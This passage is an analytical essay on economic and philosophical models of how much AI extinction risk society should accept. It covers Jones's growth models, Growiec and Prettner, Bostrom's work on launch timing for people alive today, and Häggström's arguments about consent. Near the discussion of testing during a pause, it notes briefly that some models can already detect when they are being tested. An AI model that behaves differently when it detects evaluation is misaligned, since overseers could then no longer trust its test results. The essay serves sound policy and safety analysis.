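Jones estimates *v* from the value that economists put on an American life, about $10 million. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would then value each year at $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

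If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, running it for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing a year of life worth six years of consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger at first. As people get richer, though, each year of life becomes worth more compared with what they consume. When it is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss matches the 10% gain and society should stop.

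How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how fast extra gains lose value. Economists measure it with a coefficient, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. Setting today's consumption at 1 and today's *v* at 6 gives these results:

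- With *γ* = 1, *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. This reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 4/0.10 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With *γ* = 2, *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7, a rise of 57%. It takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.
- With *γ* = 3, *v*(*c*) = 6.5*c*² − 0.5. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 27%, after 2.4 years, with a chance of extinction of about 2%.

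A planner with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times as rich. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on. The expected loss from a year of running it is 2% of six years' consumption, or 12% of one year's, while the gain is only 10%. Risk aversion makes no difference, because it affects only how *v* changes as people get richer, and *v* is already above the new stopping point of 5. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year.

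So the 33% is the total risk that builds up while each extra year is still worth its added risk, not a threshold like Aaronson's. On slightly worse terms, the same planner would accept no risk at all. Jones says that both the 1% and the 2% are "completely made up". He also chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and halving it to 5% would have the same effect as doubling the risk. There is some reason to expect worse terms early on. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not rise much until AI can do nearly all the tasks that production depends on, while an AI that is superhuman at a single task, such as software engineering, could already do great harm.

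### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With *γ* = 2 and today's well-being set at 6, the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would make people only one-sixth better off. It would justify at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction, even if the alternative were to stay at today's standard of living forever. With *γ* = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit on acceptable risk falls to one in thirteen.

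Log utility has no upper bound, so a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on higher coefficients of risk aversion.

In this model, richer people should be more cautious. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for growth of 10%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and should refuse any risk above 0.8%. The poorer person gains more from each extra dollar and gives up less comfort by dying. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, people in poor countries may therefore be more willing than Americans to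 accept the risk. But this reasoning holds only if they share in the growth, and the model assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate.

### A single gamble, and longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to the choice people usually have in mind when they discuss P(doom). Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. If it adopts AI, everyone faces a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, growth is faster from then on. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so the average lifespan is 100 years. Jones compares a future in which AI brings 10% growth with one in which it brings infinite wealth at once. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that a planner should accept in each case.

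| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* = 2, infinite wealth would now justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, half the earlier 14%, because people who turned AI down would still get richer through ordinary economic growth.

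Longer lives make far more difference than wealth once *γ* is 2 or more. A second century of life doesn't lose value the way a second fortune does, and Jones describes deaths from disease and from AI as "in the same units". A person likely to die of cancer might sensibly accept some risk of dying from AI if it came with a cure. Bostrom's argument for people alive today depends on the same trade-off.

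In Jones's model, longer lives alone justify a 25% risk of extinction, whatever the value of *γ*. The planner cares 1% less about each later year, after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so the future loses 2% of its value a year. A steady benefit of 1 a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the same benefit is worth 1/0.015, or about 67, and a 75% chance of 67 is as good as a certain 50. Growth adds the few extra percentage points in the table.

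However, part of this gain comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and his planner counts every additional person as a benefit. Someone who values longer lives but not larger populations couldn't adopt the 25% figure unchanged.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even a person who would take a gamble should be willing to pay for better odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

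The value of life points the same way. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. If *s* is the share of income to spend, Jones's formula is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first cautiously assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.8% of GDP.

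His main example is less cautious. The risk is 1% over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If the planner values only people alive now, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year if the planner also values one future generation of the same size.

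Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the right amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. In a January interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that this is far more than anyone is spending now. In slides from August 2025, Jones had called a lower figure, $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify.

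Even planners who readily accept a risk of extinction would pay a great deal to remove it. In a similar model from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with log utility would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction for growth of 30% a year. But if money could remove a 10% risk, planners with log utility would give up 70% or more of all consumption every year to remove it. On these numbers, an accelerationist who found the gamble worth taking would have no reason to oppose very large spending on safety.

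### How much weight the numbers can bear

Growiec and Prettner find much lower limits on acceptable extinction risk than Jones does for more cautious planners. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, their planner would refuse any chance of immediate extinction above 0.28%. (Their table gives 0.0028, which their text misprints as 0.0028%.) With a coefficient of 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

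Most of this difference comes from how they measure consumption. They count it in multiples of the subsistence level, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that level. With a coefficient of 1.5, people that rich already have more than 99% of the well-being that wealth could ever bring them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure is six years. Using six in their example, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Their smallest thresholds therefore deserve little weight, although wealth still justifies much less risk in both models once the coefficient is above 1.

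Both models also use estimates of risk aversion from studies of individuals. Growiec and Prettner doubt that these estimates apply to extinction. When one person dies, children and relatives carry on, but nothing makes up for the death of everyone, so humanity may have good reason to be more cautious than any individual. Jones acknowledges that in his model, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is worse, and they would accept less risk than his thresholds allow.

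No real planner weighs the gains and losses of all humanity and then decides. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Growiec and Prettner add that the choice may fall to a few politicians and chief executives who are unusually willing to take the risk or feel that they have to. The actual risk could then end up well above the threshold that almost everyone shares. Whether anyone may accept such a risk on other people's behalf is a separate question.

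#### Future generations

In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk of extinction. With *γ* = 2, caring more about the future lowers the highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. This limit falls towards zero as the planner comes to weigh all generations equally, because an endless future is at stake.

If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 91%. In this case, the value of the future shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI but only 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable. Jones's planner would therefore accept a 10-in-11 risk of extinction for a 1-in-11 chance of that future. The same concern for future people can justify either almost complete caution or a very high risk of extinction, depending on how AI affects death rates.

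*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 30% in Jones's original version and 52% with the faster population growth. It fell to 36% when each doubling of the population counted equally, and to 8% when the value of additional people fell faster than that. How to value additional people is an ethical question that economics can't settle, and the choice changes the acceptable risk more than most disagreements about AI do.

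#### Growth without AI, and time for safety work

In Jones's first model, people stop getting richer once they switch the AI off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), lets consumption keep growing by 2% a year afterwards. People then give up less by stopping, so it is better to stop sooner. With log utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At a 1% annual risk, that cuts the chance of extinction from 31% to 14%.

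The post also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI-driven growth of 30%, the pause was worthwhile only if risk aversion was low and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Risk-averse planners gained least because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so safety work had less risk to remove, and they still had to wait six months for the growth. The post also calculates the best length for a pause, but its author later found an error in those results, and the corrected code favours pausing in at least one case that the original had missed.

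These findings depend on the guess that six months of work would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a much more hopeful estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control, then chooses a value for the effectiveness of safety research that fits the project's other judgments. With that value, if a lab put all its computing power into safety, the danger from a given model would halve about every three months, so six months would cut it by roughly three-quarters.

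In Gan's main policy, a lab works only on safety at first and then follows its original path to more capable models. Because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime, the lab can follow that path with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is much less effective than the fitted value. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

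Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. This lack of measurement also affects Jones's estimates of how much to spend.

### The same threshold, release after release

Someone who has settled on a threshold can still misuse it by applying it to each release separately. Suppose Altman accepts a 2% risk of extinction and decides that GPT-5 falls just within it. Häggström points out that the same reasoning would then allow GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98^35, or about 49%, which makes extinction slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of all 35 releases at 2%, the risk from each could be no more than about 1 in 1,700.

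Accepting a larger risk of extinction each time makes extinction likely after fewer gambles. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* warns that repeated use of its most permissive version "ensures ruin". If each gamble carries a 52% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving five is less than 3%.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends mainly on whether current alignment methods work, each safe release is some evidence that they do, and the total risk rises more slowly. But later models will be more capable, so each release could be riskier than the last. In either case, the total risk across all companies and models should be compared with Aaronson's 2%, which he offered to accept once, in return for all the answers.

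Limits on risk per month have the same problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and four such companies would together have about a 38% chance if their risks were independent. The total risk would reach Aaronson's Faust parameter after two months with one company, and after about two weeks with four.

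## How does the answer change if only people alive today count?

Jones's thresholds changed greatly depending on how much weight his planner gave the distant future. Philosophers have long disagreed about whose lives matter when a choice affects who will exist. On the person-affecting view, a choice is better or worse only because of how it affects people who already exist. On the impersonal view, every life that might be lived counts, including those of people not yet conceived.

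The person-affecting view leaves out future people because their existence depends on the decision being made. A decision as large as whether to build superintelligence would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. Someone born in 2100 could not complain that another decision would have given them a better life, because under that decision they would never have been born.

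The two views lead to very different conclusions about AI because extinction and delay do different amounts of harm under each. Extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each person alive today. On the impersonal view, the far greater loss is all the lives that might have followed. Delay mainly harms people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to Bostrom. A superintelligence that could cure ageing would come too late for those who die during a delay. On the impersonal view their deaths still matter, but they are few compared with the number of people who might live later.

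### Why the impersonal view favours patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. If ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

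He draws the opposite lesson from these numbers. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If humanity could use those resources for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Someone who counts all possible lives equally should therefore almost always choose safety over speed.

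The 10-million-year figure depends on humanity staying safe for a very long time afterwards. If humanity instead faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, whatever it did about AI, its expected future would be only 1,000 years, and by the same arithmetic a percentage point would be worth about 10 years. The impersonal case for a very long delay is therefore strongest for someone who expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to end most other dangers too.

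But if superintelligence would end those dangers, waiting for it is also risky, because a war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a simple model of this trade-off that D. Binder published in 2021. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk *λ* of extinction from other causes, and let *a*(*t*) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year *t* would be aligned. An aligned one makes humanity safe for good and a misaligned one kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

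e^(−*λt*) × *a*(*t*)

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at the rate *λ* and increases the second at the rate *a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*). The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal. If safety work shrinks the risk from AI at a constant rate *r*, this happens when the remaining risk is

*λ* / (*λ* + *r*).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk falls to just under 1%. That would take 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. A permanent ban is never best in this model, because any constant background risk would eventually kill everyone.

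Some people who care about the long-run future even want to speed technology up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which it will either be secure or have perished. If the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, a civilisation that passes through the dangerous levels twice as fast is exposed to them for half as long. This is a good reason to hurry past a danger that builds up with time, such as nuclear war, but a poor reason to hurry a launch that is itself dangerous, because arriving sooner doesn't make a misaligned superintelligence any safer.

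### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. He concluded that someone who held it would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. He also concluded that they should care more about speed than someone with the impersonal view. He quantified that trade-off in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

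He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of that, launching increases life expectancy when

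(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives about 0.029, so *x* can be as high as 97%. The general rule also allows for life getting better. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If each year of life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. The limit is much lower if superintelligence doesn't defeat ageing. If it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, they should accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or one third. The limit rises to two thirds if all 60 years are also twice as good.

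### How long to wait

Developers can delay superintelligent AI without giving it up, and waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. Bostrom therefore looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. The table shows how long developers should wait by that measure, depending on the risk of launching today and the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

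| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper misprints the 31.4 years as 14.3, as a reader who rebuilt the model noticed.)

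If launching today carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%. The chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of one part in 40. But in the model, each person also has a one-in-40 chance of dying during that year. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only eight months.

Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because it soon removes most of the danger. They can also be short when it is very slow, because people die while little improves. In the model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

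(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, with each person's own chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction. That one change raises the acceptable risk from just under 1% to about 19% when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Starting from 20%, it shortens the wait from 29 years to eight months. If safety work removes only 1% a year, people alive today should launch at any risk below 69%.

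#### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications. In the next table, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years all count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
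| Life after success is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Caring less about later years favours waiting, because the distant centuries then count for less while the danger of dying soon matters nearly as much as before. The effect is largest when safety work is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But when life after success is much better, caring less about later years can have the opposite effect, because people want the better life to start sooner.

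Risk aversion here applies to years of life instead of wealth. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though their average lifespan would stay the same. Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people choose between treatments. This lengthens most delays by a year or two. In the last row of the table, someone who starts with a 50% risk waits 8.4 years and still launches with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

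#### Priority for the worst-off

The best date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and all life-years count equally, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of only about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. People whose lives are painful or poor also have less to lose and more to gain.

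Many moral views give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this would move the best launch date earlier, because the sick and the old may die before launching becomes safer. He finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This would favour a longer wait, because young people would have the most to lose from a bad launch and the old would have little to gain from a good one. He thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value living longer,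 but little evidence of how much anyone would value living past 800.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

In the model so far, safety work always moves at the same speed. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up suddenly when AGI arrives, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

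In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years and 2% after that. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best policy is to pause for 9.4 months after it arrives. But if developers could build AGI immediately, they should build it and then pause for 1.3 years.

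Waiting for AGI to arrive in five years and then pausing leaves a risk of about 9% at launch. Rushing to AGI and then pausing leaves a risk of about 10%, but the launch happens four and a half years sooner. For people alive today, the earlier launch is worth the added risk. On the impersonal view, four and a half years is far too little to gain for giving up roughly a percentage point of safety, which Bostrom judged in 2003 to be worth a delay of 10 million years.

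The pause ends after 1.3 years because safety work then slows, reducing the remaining risk by only 5% a year. Another year would lower a 10% risk by about half a percentage point, while each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

Rushing to AGI works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. The developers would probably have rivals a few months behind them, and a 1.3-year pause is longer than any current lead. Studying the AGI before launch must also be safe, but a dangerous system used inside the company could do harm during the pause. Critics who believe the important problems appear only when failure is fatal would expect much less from the first four months of study.

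The best length for a pause also depends on how quickly people are dying. If death rates doubled when AGI arrived, perhaps because weaker AI had helped someone make a biological weapon, the best pause in a similar scenario with AGI already available would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, starting from a 20% risk. If other medical advances cured ageing first, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 for people who value each year only 1.5% less than the one before. In one of Bostrom's examples, a treatment expected within five years that cuts age-related decline by 90% might justify waiting 50 years for superintelligence.

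He also considers developers who don't know at first how dangerous the system is and test it during the pause. They launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails. In the scenario where AGI is already available, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In a scenario where later safety work is faster, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. People do better in both scenarios because the launch date depends on the test results. These gains would shrink if models could detect the tests, as some already can.

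### Is 97% a recommendation?

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In practice, he suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down near the end, and he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire.

One reader challenged a footnote in which he says that P(doom) can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. Under that definition, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader thought almost everyone would find the first option horrifying, and that the second is worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

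Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and his later models include more of what people care about. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

His reply deals with the 97%, but the reader's objection also applies at lower risks. In the later, more cautious models, launching is still often the best choice with about a one-in-five chance of extinction. Killing a fifth of humanity to give everyone else a longer life would also horrify most people.

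Häggström thinks the paper's narrow scope is part of the problem. He calls the passage limiting the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer objections to a reckless conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim under criticism while readers come away with a much bolder one. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving future generations for a later paper, which might come too late. He is particularly worried about Amodei reading the current one.

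The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague endorsement of developing AI faster, which Bostrom called "plausible". Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a better view and so worth studying separately.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the 2003 paper shows that Bostrom didn't invent the distinction to excuse an accelerationist conclusion. But Häggström is right that people can easily repeat the conclusion without its conditions. The version on Bostrom's website says it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version on LessWrong says only that this is "plausible", and it opens with a warning that other factors matter too. A company executive who wanted to justify continuing could quote the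 website version accurately and still mislead people.

### What people alive today care about

Even if only existing people count, their wishes for the future can count too, along with how long and how pleasantly they live. Many of them want their children to have good lives or humanity to continue, and Kulveit objected that the model leaves most of this out. Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

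Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive, which almost always favours waiting. He leaves that wish to the impersonal analysis he has not yet written.

People disagree about how strong the wish is. One of Bostrom's defenders points out that people are having fewer children and have done little to stop climate change. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom says governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

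But his results change a great deal if people care even slightly about the future. The reader who found the misprint also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from another 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. No case in the main table would still call for an immediate launch. So the person-affecting view supports a quick launch only if people alive today are unwilling to give up even a modest part of a very long life to protect future generations.

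Häggström doubts that people would accept the gamble even for themselves. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalism to risk people's lives on a philosopher's argument that they misunderstand their own interests.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Bostrom's high limits depend mainly on superintelligence curing ageing for most people, and much less on how soon it does so. If the cure took 20 years, and people went on dying at the usual rate until then, the limit in the simple model would fall only from 97% to 95%, because most people would still live to benefit.

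If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a cure, life expectancy after success would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would be 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the highest risk worth taking would be 25%. The results are the same if the cure is certain but only one person in ten, or one in a hundred, can get it. In that case, though, most people would be risking their lives so that a minority could live for centuries, and the average would not reflect how much the majority stood to lose. Bostrom largely leaves aside who would get the benefits.

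Impatience matters nearly as much. To people who care 3% less about each later year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years now, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%, or to about 7% if the chance of a cure is also only one in ten. If life after success were also twice as good for everyone, that 7% would rise to 54%. An impatient person who doubts the cure would therefore accept a high risk only if they expected life to be much better, not just longer.

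The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gives people 40 more years on average by assuming that each has a constant 2.5% chance of dying every year, but most people die late in life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population each year, less than a third of the rate in his model. The risk limit for launching now rather than never stays at 97%, since people still have 40 years left on average. But with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years, even for someone who cares nothing about future generations. A 5% risk would still justify launching immediately.

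Finally, the model treats death as the worst outcome. Some commenters worried that superintelligence might leave most people under the permanent control of whoever commanded it. If such a life could be worse than death, even people who cared only about themselves should accept less risk. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving the dead for later revival, would also favour a later launch, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation. He never estimates how likely a cure for ageing is without superintelligence, although by his own account a cure could justify decades of delay.

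## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Suppose Bostrom's calculation for people alive today is right, and launching superintelligence soon would lengthen the average life. A few companies would still be risking the lives of eight billion people, having asked almost none of them. In medicine, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would probably save the patient's life. Critics who apply the same requirement of consent to AI would object to the present course even if they accepted all the optimists' figures.

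### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Hardly anyone would accept that risk to save five minutes.

In August 2025, when Altman was about to release GPT-5, Häggström named three differences between Altman and the driver: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

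The second difference is less clear than he suggests. Each passenger stands to lose the same thing in both cases, but the possible gain from superintelligence is far more than five minutes. Bostrom would probably prefer an example in which the taxi is taking sick people to hospital, some of whom will die if they wait for the bridge. Jumping might then be a sensible bet, but the driver should still ask, and the healthy passengers might refuse. So the taxi example supports the companies' duty to ask more than it supports any particular answer.

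Superintelligence differs from the taxi ride in two other ways. Nobody can opt out of its risks the way a nervous passenger can get out of a taxi. And a developer that waits may see a rival impose the same risk on the same people. That is a good reason to want one rule for all developers, but it doesn't give any of them permission to go ahead.

Some AI developers also think the risk is well above 1%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate could include disasters short of extinction.

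Häggström finds one precedent for accepting such a risk on everyone's behalf. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project was secret, so the public had no chance to object. AI companies discuss their risks openly, which makes it harder to excuse them for not asking the public.

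### Why medical consent does not transfer

Informed consent works in medicine because a treatment mostly affects one person, who can refuse it without stopping anyone else from having it. A superintelligence would affect everyone at once. Häggström takes the dilemma this creates from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. If people have no veto, Hansson thinks nobody should call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

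A universal veto also gives an answer only if everyone already agrees on what should happen when people disagree. A woman dying of cancer could veto a delay just as her neighbour could veto a launch, and one of the two has to happen.

People also impose small risks on each other all the time. Häggström says he wouldn't object if the driver's manoeuvre had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. In a 2003 paper, *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson suggested that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also rely on buses and ambulances, and many of them drive. AI companies would have trouble meeting this condition today. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, but has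 much less assurance of sharing in the gains.

Häggström's fallback is democratic consent. In 2025 he asked for elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and accuses Bostrom of elitism for not mentioning consent. He thinks the companies need consent even if nothing goes wrong, because success would transform work and the rest of society.

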